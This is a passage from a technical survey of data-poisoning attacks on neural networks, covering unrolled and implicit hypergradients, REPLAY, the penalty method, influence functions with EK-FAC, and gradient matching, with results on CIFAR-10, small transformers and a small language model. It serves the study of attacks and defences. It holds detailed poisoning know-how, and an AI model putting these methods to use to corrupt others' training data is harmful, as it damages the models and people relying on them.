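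Differentiating through the whole run is difficult because it takes so much memory. The backward pass needs the parameters of every step in reverse order, but ordinary training overwrites them. Standard differentiation software records the result of every elementary operation, which according to Engstrom and colleagues would take terabytes for a whole run, even on MNIST. Saving only the state between steps takes much less, but still too much for a large model. The popular optimiser Adam stores two extra numbers for each parameter, so each state of a billion-parameter model takes 12 gigabytes, and a run of 1,024 steps would fill about 12 terabytes.

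### Truncated unrolling and MetaPoison

The first attempts to apply this idea to neural networks differentiated through only a few training steps. In 2017, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues introduced back-gradient optimisation, which Lu and colleagues describe as a form of unrolling over a fixed number of steps. The attack needed about 90 days for a small convolutional network. On a plain three-layer network, it took 239 hours and lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.37 points.

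Stopping the backward pass after $K$ steps limits memory use but distorts the hypergradient. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, the same change to the training gradient moves the parameters 100 times further in the flatter direction after full convergence. After two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it moves them 0.19 in the steeper direction and 0.20 in the flatter one. An attacker who unrolls only two steps therefore treats the directions as almost equally easy to exploit, and the resulting update can point the wrong way.

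MetaPoison, the 2020 attack by Huang and colleagues, unrolls only two training steps on each of its 24 models and averages the resulting hypergradients. Averaging makes the poison less dependent on a particular set of starting parameters, but it cannot remove an error that all 24 hypergradients share. Lu and colleagues adapted MetaPoison to lower overall accuracy and ran it for 60 poison updates. With 3% poison, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.05 points and took 108 hours. Their own method, total gradient descent ascent, lowered it by 5.54 points and took 162 hours. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the test is somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, which was built for targeted attacks.

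Total gradient descent ascent uses the implicit hypergradient, which Lu and colleagues describe as the limit of unrolling as the number of steps goes to infinity. Earlier attacks usually trained the model for one step between poison updates. Lu and colleagues used 20 steps, arguing that a victim trains to convergence and that the simulation should come closer to this.

Their method uses a warm start, meaning that it continues from the current model after each update. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, found that warm starts can help in a data-poisoning experiment, although their own method stayed competitive without them. Their theory covers inner problems in which every training step brings any two sets of parameters closer together. A strongly convex loss has this property with a small enough learning rate, but deep networks in general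 do not.

### The penalty method

Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid both the stored path and the inverse Hessian. They treat the model's parameters as unknowns alongside the poison, and penalise any parameters at which the training gradient is not zero. In a poisoning problem, the attacker minimises

$$-A(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta;D\cup P)\big\|^2,$$

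alternating between steps on $\theta$ and steps on $P$ while the weight $\gamma$ grows. If $\theta$ minimises this expression for the current poison, its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and so

$$\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A.$$

The right-hand side is the vector that makes implicit differentiation computationally demanding. Here the attacker gets it from the small remaining training gradient, without solving a separate system of equations. The derivative of the penalised objective with respect to $P$ is then $\gamma M^{\top}\nabla_\theta L$. This is the implicit hypergradient at that $\theta$, with its sign reversed because the attacker is now minimising. In the averaging example with $\gamma=100$, the minimising parameter is 11.0101 and the hypergradient is 0.0101. Both approach the exact values of 11 and 0.01 as $\gamma$ grows.

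The method keeps only the current parameters and poison, so its memory use does not grow with the number of training steps. On a ten-dimensional test problem, it converged with a single training step per outer update, while implicit differentiation needed at least ten and unrolling needed more. Like single-level reformulations, it can settle at a maximum or saddle point of the training loss, because the gradient is zero there too. Mehra and Hamm therefore add a multiple of the training loss, which pushes the parameters towards a minimum, and gradually reduce it towards zero during the optimisation.

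Mehra and Hamm tested poisoning on a frozen InceptionV3, an image encoder that represents each image as 2,048 numbers, with a linear head that distinguishes dogs from fish. For each target image, the attacker added one poisoned image. They raised the limit on the total size of the edit from 1 to 16 and recorded the first value at which a retrained head misclassified the target. At equal distortion, their attack succeeded more often than feature collision, which moves the poison's representation towards the target's without simulating any training.

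The result supports the bi-level view, but in an easy case, because the victim trains only a linear head. Mehra and Hamm also kept the feature-collision term in their objective, so the experiment measures what simulated training adds to feature collision and doesn't show how well the bi-level attack would work alone.

### Replaying the run to save memory

In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through every training step. Their algorithm, REPLAY, computes the same hypergradient as full unrolling but stores only a few intermediate states. Training is repeatable once the batches, image distortions and all other random choices are fixed, so the algorithm can delete a state and later recover it by rerunning training from an earlier one.

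For a run of 1,024 steps with a branching factor $k$ of 4, REPLAY divides the run into four segments of 256 steps and saves the state at the start of each. The backward pass begins at the end of training, so the program reruns the last segment, divides it into four parts of 64 steps and saves their starting states. It divides the last part in the same way each time, into parts of 16 steps, then 4, then 1. It then differentiates backwards through the steps it has just recovered, deletes their states and moves on to the part before them.

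There are $\log_4 1{,}024=5$ levels of division, with at most four saved states at each, so the program never holds more than about 20 states. At each level, the reruns add up to about one complete training run over the whole backward pass. Together with the original run, this makes

$$1+\log_k T=1+\log_4 1{,}024=6$$

training runs, plus the work of differentiating through each step. The memory grows as $k\log_k T$. Doubling the length of training adds half a level at $k=4$, or about two states, whereas saving everything would double the storage.

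The choice of $k$ trades memory for computation. The last column below applies the formulas to a billion-parameter model trained with Adam.

| Method, for 1,024 steps | Training runs | Stored states | Memory for the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1 | 1,024 | 12.3 terabytes |
| REPLAY, $k=32$ | 3 | 64 | 768 gigabytes |
| REPLAY, $k=4$ | 6 | 20 | 240 gigabytes |
| REPLAY, $k=2$ | 11 | 20 | 240 gigabytes |

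An older approach, reversible learning, stores no states and computes each earlier state from the one after it. Engstrom and colleagues decided against it because many common optimisers, including plain stochastic gradient descent, cannot be run in reverse, and rounding errors cause problems in the others.

### Making training smooth enough

An exact hypergradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the derivatives were infinite, and most did not help the optimisation. Derivatives can blow up because each backward step in the recurrence for $q_t$ multiplies $q$ by $I-\alpha H_t$, which makes $q$ larger in any direction where the loss curves downwards, or upwards too steeply for the learning rate. A factor of 1.1 per step grows to about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 steps, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

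Even a finite hypergradient describes only very small changes in the poison. If the outcome of training varies erratically with the data, the hypergradient at one point gives no guidance a short distance away. Engstrom and colleagues use the term "metasmooth" for training procedures whose outcome changes steadily, and they devised a test that needs three training runs. They train once on the original data, once with a small random change $hv$ added to it, and once with $2hv$. Call the resulting parameters $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$. The score is

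$$\hat S=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{h,j}-\theta_{0,j})\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{2h,j}-\theta_{h,j}),$$

where the weight $w_j$ is parameter $j$'s share of the total movement from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{2h}$. The score is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if every parameter turns back. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, one that moves from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5 and another that moves from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.1. Their weights are five-sixths and one-sixth, and the score is 0.67.

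With this test, Engstrom and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Smoothness improved most when they placed the layers that normalise the network's internal values before the non-linear functions instead of after them, and when they scaled down the final output. Wider networks were also smoother. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and the smoothness score strongly predicted how far an attacker could raise the validation loss by following the hypergradient.

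### The CIFAR-10 attack

To test poisoning, Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 training images (2.5%) and change their labels, including to mixtures of several classes. The replacements started as copies of the originals. For each update of the poison, the researchers trained a new model from random parameters on reshuffled data, measured its loss on a batch of validation images and used REPLAY to compute the hypergradient. They then moved every poisoned value by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss, and clipped any pixel that left the valid range.

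Every update used new starting parameters and a new data order, so the attack did not adapt to a single random seed. Over many updates, it approximately optimised the average over seeds. Each update also served as a retraining test, because it involved training a new model from scratch on the current poison.

The attack reduced test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Under the same pixel limits, the strongest earlier attack, gradient cancelling, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gradient cancelling first chooses a bad set of parameters, then searches for poisoned data that makes the training gradient zero at those parameters. Its inventors reported larger drops in 2023, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values.

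The victim in this experiment used the metasmooth training procedure, which an attacker cannot impose in practice. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned data, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack kept about 70% of its effect without smooth training, although the clean data and the type of network stayed the same.

This is the best evidence that simulating training improves the attack, and the margin over gradient cancelling is too large to dismiss. It does not show how much of the simulation was necessary. Engstrom and colleagues did not run the same attack with a shorter backward pass, so the advantage may come partly from retraining the model after each update or from optimising the labels. The attack could also change images by any amount within the range of valid colours, so it provides little evidence about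 clean-label attacks, where the edits must be small and the labels correct.

### Hypergradients from approximate curvature

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for implicit differentiation while keeping curvature information. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) criticise two common shortcuts. They object that short unrolling introduces truncation bias, and that replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which removes the need for an inverse, ignores curvature entirely. They point out that the second shortcut is equivalent to unrolling a single step.

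Their alternative approximates the curvature of each layer separately. Suppose a layer has a weight matrix $W$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and turns an input $a$ into $Wa$. The method, known as KFAC, uses two small matrices, $A_W$ and $B_W$. The first is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over the data, and the second is a similar average for gradients at the layer's output. If $V$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the approximate product with the inverse Hessian is

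$$B_W^{-1}\,V\,A_W^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while $A_W$ and $B_W$ together have two million. KFAC achieves this reduction by ignoring interactions between layers and by averaging the inputs and the gradients separately, as if they were unrelated. It also approximates a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature, which avoids one of the problems conjugate gradient has with deep networks.

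Liao and colleagues report that KFAC offers a better balance of accuracy and time than conjugate gradient and consistently outperforms unrolling. Their largest model was BERT, a language model from 2018. In that experiment they learned how much weight to give each example in a noisy training set, and KFAC used less memory than conjugate gradient. Their criticism of truncation does not apply to REPLAY, which differentiates through the whole run. Their method depends on the implicit formula, and they acknowledge that practitioners usually apply that formula to a model that has not reached a minimum.

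For regression, where the model predicts a number, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a victim who notices the poison may discard the whole dataset. They therefore add a second goal to the attacker's outer problem, so that the attacker tries to reduce the risk of detection as well as increase the prediction error. This often favours many slightly altered points over a few extreme ones. An attacker can alter that many points if, for example, thousands of identical sensors share the same security flaw.

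Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that such attacks bypass existing defences for linear regression and neural networks, even though the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. They also found that some defences left the model worse off than no defence. They propose a new defence, BayesClean, which rejects points according to how uncertain a Bayesian model is about its predictions. The results illustrate an advantage of the bi-level formulation, which lets an attacker add a goal by changing the outer objective without altering the victim's training.

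### Computing time and knowledge of the victim

Even when it uses little memory, differentiating through training takes far longer than training. Besides the reruns, REPLAY has to differentiate through steps that are themselves gradient computations, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues note that their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and cannot use the specialised software that speeds up normal training. The attacker has to compute the updates one after another, so extra machines can only speed up the work within each update.

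The 2020 SimCLR training run took about an hour and a half for 100 epochs, or roughly 31,000 steps at the default batch size. With $k=32$, REPLAY would need three levels and store at most 96 states. Each update of the poison would take four training runs, or six hours, so a thousand updates would take 250 days on the same hardware, before counting the extra time for backward steps. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that smaller proxy models and better engineering could reduce the compute time considerably.

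In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. They call differentiating through the training of such a model "computationally expensive and generally intractable", and match gradients instead.

An attacker also needs detailed information to simulate the victim's training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker had all the clean training images and knew the full training procedure except the random seed. For their regression attacks, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data, the model and its loss. Someone who plants a few pages in a web crawl knows much less about the other pages. A more exact hypergradient for the wrong dataset or network may be no better than a crude one. Needing this information is less of a problem for defenders,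 who know their own data and training code.

In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues tested poisoning only on CIFAR-10, not on a large language model, though they mention poisoning text as a possible way to stop others from training on it without permission. They also used their method on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to choose useful fine-tuning data from a pool of 270,679 examples. The fine-tuning trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones frozen. The example weights they optimised entered training at a single step, 150 steps before the end, so the hypergradient had to pass through only the last 150 steps.

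## The case for one influence-function estimate

An attacker can train one model on clean data and use it to estimate how an edit to the data would have changed the result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this idea to deep learning. The influence function comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, where it measured how strongly a fitted model depends on single observations. The attacker makes a linear approximation around the trained model and chooses the edits with the largest estimated benefit, without simulating the training that follows.

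Editing one example barely changes a large training set, so retraining should produce a model close to the old one, where a linear approximation is most accurate. An influence estimate also takes much less computation than REPLAY, because it needs one trained model for the whole attack rather than several training runs for each update of the poison. The same calculation ranks all the training examples by their effect on the attacker's objective, which helps the attacker choose which ones to edit.

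### The effect of an edited example

Let the training set contain $n$ examples, and write $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on one example $z$. Training has produced parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, whose Hessian is $H$. To replace $z$ with an edited version $z+\delta$, move a weight $\epsilon$ from the old example to the new one:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z+\delta,\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

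At $\epsilon=0$ this is ordinary training on clean data. At $\epsilon=1/n$ the original example has lost all its weight and the edited one has taken its place. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition, as in the derivation of the hypergradient, gives at $\epsilon=0$

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_\theta\ell(z+\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0.$$

Solving for $d\theta/d\epsilon$ and multiplying by $1/n$ gives the estimated change in the parameters:

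$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n\,H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(z+\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

So far the only approximation is in the weight, and $\delta$ can be of any size. Koh and Liang point out that this version therefore also covers discrete changes, such as a replaced word or a different label. If the edit is small, the difference between the two gradients is roughly the mixed derivative times $\delta$, and a second approximation gives

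$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n\,H^{-1}\left[\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}\right]\delta.$$

This is the implicit derivative $-H^{-1}M$ from the bi-level problem, applied to one example and evaluated on the clean data. The influence approach reuses this derivative for the entire attack instead of retraining to compute a new one.

### The best edit under a norm limit

The attacker cares about the objective $A$, which changes by about $\nabla_\theta A^{\top}\Delta\theta$. Substituting the estimate for $\Delta\theta$ gives an objective that is linear in the edit:

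$$\Delta A\approx g^{\top}\delta,\qquad g=-\frac1n\left[\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}\right]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta A(\hat\theta).$$

For an image, $g$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. A linear objective grows without end as $\delta$ grows, so the best edit depends on the limit in the poisoning budget. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ may be at most $r$, the best edit is the gradient scaled to that length,

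$$\delta=r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If instead each entry may change by at most $r$, the attacker moves every entry by $r$ in the direction that increases the estimated gain, so $\delta_j=r\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$. For example, if $g=(3,-4)$ and $r=0.1$, the best edit under the limit on length is $(0.06,-0.08)$, with an estimated gain of 0.5, while the best edit under the limit on each entry is $(0.1,-0.1)$, with an estimated gain of 0.7.

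As with the implicit hypergradient, the attacker solves once for the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$ and then obtains

$$g=-\frac1n\,\nabla_z\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}v\big)$$

for each example. Standard software can differentiate this product without ever storing the mixed derivative. The same $v$ also ranks the candidates, because $-v^{\top}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ estimates how fast the objective rises when example $z$ gets more weight. A new goal changes only $\nabla_\theta A$, so the attacker has to recompute $v$ but can keep the trained model and the curvature estimate.

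The estimated gain from editing several examples is the sum of the estimates for each edit. Two edits with an estimated gain of 0.1 each have a joint estimate of 0.2, even if the first would move the model so far that the second added nothing.

### A worked example

A one-parameter regression shows how accurate the estimate is for edits of different sizes. Fitting $y=\theta x$ by least squares to four points, each with $x=1$, $y=2$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, gives $\theta=2$. An attacker who wants to raise $\theta$ can change the $x$ of one point to $1+\delta$.

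Here $H$ is the average of $x^2$, which is 1, and the mixed derivative is $2\theta x-y=2$. With $n=4$, the influence estimate is

$$\theta\approx2-\tfrac14\cdot2\,\delta=2-0.5\,\delta.$$

Least squares has an explicit solution, the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, so the exact answer is

$$\theta=\frac{8+2\delta}{4+2\delta+\delta^2}.$$

The table compares the two. Its third column uses the full difference between the gradients, which for this problem gives $2-0.5\,\delta(1+\delta)$.

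| Edit $\delta$ | Linear estimate | Estimate from the full gradient difference | Exact refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.950 | 1.945 | 1.948 |
| −0.1 | 2.050 | 2.045 | 2.047 |
| −0.5 | 2.250 | 2.125 | 2.154 |
| −0.54 | 2.270 | 2.124 | 2.155 |
| −1 | 2.500 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

If the attacker can move the point by at most 0.1, the closed-form solution is $\delta=-0.1$, and the estimate is off by 0.003. If the limit is 1, the solution is $\delta=-1$, and the linear estimate of $\theta$ is 2.5. But this moves the point to $x=0$, where the prediction is zero whatever $\theta$ is, so the point has no effect on the fit and refitting gives 2.0. The best move is $\delta\approx-0.54$, which raises $\theta$ to 2.155.

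Most of the error at large $\delta$ comes from treating the edit as small. The full gradient difference is exact at $\delta=-1$ and highest at $\delta=-0.5$, where the exact refit gives 2.154, almost the best possible result. An attacker can find that value of $\delta$ by taking many small steps, recomputing $g$ at the edited point after each one while keeping $v$ fixed. This is still a one-shot approximation, since no step trains a new model.

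### Damping

Deep networks rarely reach a minimum or have an invertible Hessian, so practitioners use damping, which replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ for some positive constant $\lambda$. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, adding 1 to the training gradient then moves the estimate by $\frac{1}{h+\lambda}$ instead of $\frac1h$. With $\lambda=0.01$, this movement falls from 1 to 0.99 in a direction of curvature 1, and from 10,000 to 99 in a nearly flat direction of curvature 0.0001.

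Damping can also compensate for training that stops early. In the earlier example of a run that stopped after 1,000 steps, the true movement was 63. The implicit formula gave 100, while the damped formula with $\lambda=0.01$ gives 50, which is closer. But the right $\lambda$ depends on how long the victim trains, and an attacker who simulates no training can only guess it.

When the loss curves downwards in some direction, $\lambda$ must exceed the size of that negative curvature, or the estimate will point the wrong way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which describes how the loss would curve if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G+\lambda I$ has an inverse for any $\lambda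 > 0$.

The damped formula describes something different from full retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not it converged. The formula is the exact derivative, at $\epsilon=0$, of the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on example $i$ has moved from its old output. The resulting model responds to the new example while its other outputs and its parameters stay close to what they were. Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response function.

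Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates only against this local response and left open how well that response matches the effects of actual training. They expect it to miss large changes in how a network represents its data. A poisoning attack has to work after actual training, so a good match with the local response is not enough to show that the attack will succeed.

### EK-FAC, an affordable inverse

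Koh and Liang computed $v$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, estimated each time from a small random sample of the data. Each step applies a factor of the form $I-\alpha H$, as in the backward pass of unrolling, but $H$ is always the Hessian of the finished model. According to Grosse and colleagues, an accurate result often takes thousands of these products, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the attacker has to repeat the process for every new objective.

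With KFAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that Liao and colleagues used for bi-level problems, an attacker inverts two small matrices per layer, $A_W$ for the inputs and $B_W$ for the output gradients. The attacker can then reuse these inverses to compute $v$ for any objective with only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

KFAC treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as unrelated, which can distort the curvature. Suppose a layer has one weight. For half the examples, its input is 1 and its output gradient is 3, and for the other half the values are swapped. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is always 3, so the curvature is $3^2=9$. KFAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, both 5, and gets 25. The estimated response of this weight is then almost three times too small.

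EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected KFAC, reduces this error by measuring the curvature directly. The KFAC matrix for a layer has a set of eigenvectors, perpendicular directions in which its curvatures act independently. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million of these directions, and KFAC derives their curvatures from only 2,000 numbers. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each derived curvature with the average squared gradient along its direction, estimated from the training data. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value of 9.

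To use the correction, let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the eigenvectors of $A_W$ and $B_W$, and let $\Lambda$ be the table of measured curvatures. If $V$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective for the layer, arranged like its weight matrix, then the layer's part of the damped product is

$$Q_B\Big[\big(Q_B^{\top}VQ_A\big)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda)\Big]Q_A^{\top},$$

where $\oslash$ means division entry by entry, and $\lambda$ is added to every entry of $\Lambda$. The calculation expresses $V$ in the eigenvector directions, divides each component by its damped curvature, and converts the result back. Collecting the two small matrices takes one pass over a sample of the data, and measuring the curvatures takes another. In both passes, the gradients use labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions, because the average over those labels gives the Gauss-Newton matrix.

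In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier model in this line of work had 300 million. On the models where they compared the two, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each word fragment separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information across a text.

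Grosse and colleagues were looking for training texts that explain a model's behaviour and did not edit any data, but two of their findings matter for poisoning. Even with a fast inverse, an attacker must compute a gradient for every candidate text, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the pre-training data. They also found that influence on typical outputs was spread over many texts. An attacker who can edit only a few documents may therefore have little effect on behaviour that a language model has learned from many texts.

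Even with the eigenvalue correction, EK-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists further assumptions for the convolutional layers of image networks, including that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) ranks EK-FAC above KFAC in accuracy, but below less simplified curvature matrices. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that EK-FAC gave the best balance of accuracy and computing time on a very small language model. *Under the Influence* (2026) found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction.

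### The first attack, on a frozen encoder

Koh and Liang first checked that influence functions could predict the effect of removing a training example. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. They then tried a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged. With damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters, which was an easier test than training from a new random start.

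Their 2017 attack used a frozen Inception v3 image encoder and trained only a linear head to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each class. The head classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and the attacker tried to flip each of these correct predictions by editing a few training images. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker moved every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction of the sign of $g$, and cancelled any change that would alter the image after rounding to the usual 256 levels per colour.

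Editing one training image flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Editing two flipped 77%, and editing ten flipped all but one. In another test, Koh and Liang tried to flip the predictions for 30 pictures of the same dog at once, and one edited training image flipped 16 of them. That image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Examples like this have large gradients, so an attacker can influence the model more by editing them.

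The edits barely changed the pixels, but they moved an image's representation in the encoder by about the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class. A defender who inspects representations might therefore notice the poison. Because of the rounding rule, the edited image also becomes identical to the original when saved in an ordinary 8-bit format, so the poison works only if the victim accepts images with finer colour values.

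These results are strong evidence for the derivative but weak evidence for skipping retraining, because Koh and Liang retrained the head after every round. Retraining was practical because the head was linear, and it gave each step an up-to-date model. They describe the attack as mathematically equivalent to earlier ones on support vector machines and logistic regression. They expect it to become harder with more training examples, and note that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much.

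### Editing 100 images in CIFAR-10

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack with no retraining between updates, followed by training of the whole network. The attacker has full access to a surrogate model and a representative sample of the training data, and can edit a small share of existing examples, but cannot control the order of the data or any later training.

They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. For each test image and target class, they used EK-FAC to compute $v$ and rank the training images by influence. They selected the 100 images, about 0.2% of the set, whose removal, by their account, would most help the attacker. They changed the pixels of these images in 50 small steps and left the labels alone. They then trained the model saved after the ninth epoch for one more epoch on the edited data.

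Rosser and colleagues set the damping to $10^{-8}$, so it affected only directions that were almost perfectly flat. A larger value would have reduced the weight of flat directions, where short retraining moves the parameters least. They did not report how changing the damping affects the attack.

The experiment tried all ten classes as targets for each of 200 test images, a total of 2,000 trials. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23.2 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the target was the model's top prediction rose from 10% to 37.35%. It started at 10% because one of the ten targets for each image was the class the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the top prediction to the target 547 times, or 30%.

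An attack can therefore raise the target class's probability and still fall far short of success. On average, the log-odds of the target class rose by 5.14, which multiplies the odds by about 170. A target class that starts with a probability of 0.001% would then reach only 0.17%. The rise in probability had a standard deviation of 27.6 points, which was larger than the average rise, so the attack was much more effective for some combinations of image and target than for others.

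Rosser and colleagues compared the attack with simpler ones in 50 trials each. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Editing random images, or those with the most positive influence, made the attack much weaker, so the choice of images matters too. The attack also did better than replacing one influential training image with a copy of the test image under the wrong label. Replacing all 100 selected images with such copies raised the target probability more than the influence-based edits, although the edits came close in some trials.

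An attacker who can insert mislabelled copies of the target therefore has a simpler and stronger method. The influence-based attack is useful when the attacker cannot change labels, or when a defender would notice 100 copies of the same picture, but Rosser and colleagues did not test whether the edited images get past a defence.

When Rosser and colleagues repeated the experiment from earlier checkpoints, up to a full ten epochs from the beginning, the attack's effect generally shrank with each additional epoch of retraining. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the parameters at which the attacker computed it. The 37% figure comes from the shortest retraining, in which the victim had already spent nine of ten epochs on clean data, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a victim who trains on the poisoned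 data from the start. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also notes this decay, and Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pre-training.

The poison transferred weakly to another architecture. Rosser and colleagues computed edits on the ResNet and on a simple convolutional network, then trained both models on each poisoned dataset. They tried three test images for each of the 100 combinations of true and target class. The poison transferred better from the convolutional network to the ResNet than in the other direction, and for many combinations it raised the target probability by 20 to 50 points. These figures are the best results for each combination, so an attacker who gets one attempt should expect a smaller increase.

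### Small transformers and language models

The attack had less effect on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Rosser and colleagues trained a transformer with about 4.8 million parameters to encrypt text by moving each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. To make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt, the attacker edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples. These edits changed the vectors that represent the letters inside the model, so an attacker who supplies only text could not make them.

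In one detailed case, with a 29-letter alphabet, the target shift gained more probability than any other wrong shift, but the model still strongly preferred the correct answer. Across 1,517 experiments with alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, the attack worked better on the 26-letter alphabet when the difference between the prompted shift and the target shared a factor with 26. Transformers often learn this kind of arithmetic by placing numbers around a circle, and Rosser and colleagues think the edits exploit regularities in that arrangement. They conclude that the method mainly amplifies patterns a model has already learned. This fits the mathematics, since the attacker computes every edit from the existing model's gradients and curvature.

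Rosser and colleagues' largest test used a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. The goal was to make the model predict one animal's name where the story called for another. The attacker edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, changing around 19 word fragments in each, or about 10% of its text. The researchers then repeated only those last steps on the edited data.

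Text makes the optimisation harder because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Rosser and colleagues represented each position as a mixture of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, adjusted the mixtures in small steps, and then chose the most heavily weighted token at each position. The resulting text can differ considerably from the optimised mixtures, so the estimated gain may disappear.

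In most of the 90 pairings of different animals, the edits moved the model in the intended direction. The target animal's probability also rose more than those of the eight uninvolved animals. But the target became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. Rosser and colleagues suggest several causes, including less accurate influence estimates, the much larger dataset and the difficulty of editing text. These all changed together between the image and language experiments, so it is unclear whether a better curvature estimate alone would make the attack work.

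## The case for matching gradients at a fixed model

An attacker may not have to predict the final model. Training takes many small steps, and if each step on the poisoned examples also moves the model towards the attacker's objective, the victim's training will achieve that objective. In gradient matching, the attacker therefore keeps one trained model fixed and edits the poisoned examples until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's objective. Influence-function attacks also start from one trained model, but unlike gradient matching, they need an estimate of the inverse Hessian.

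### One training step

Let $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=-A(\theta)$ be the goal's loss, which falls as the model becomes more useful to the attacker. In a targeted attack it is the ordinary loss on the target with the wrong label. Write $g_a$ for its gradient and $g_p$ for the average training gradient of the poisoned examples, both at the current parameters. A step of size $\alpha$ on the poison changes $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha g_p$, and a first-order expansion gives

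$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g_p)\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,g_a^{\top}g_p.$$

For a small enough step, the goal's loss falls whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees.

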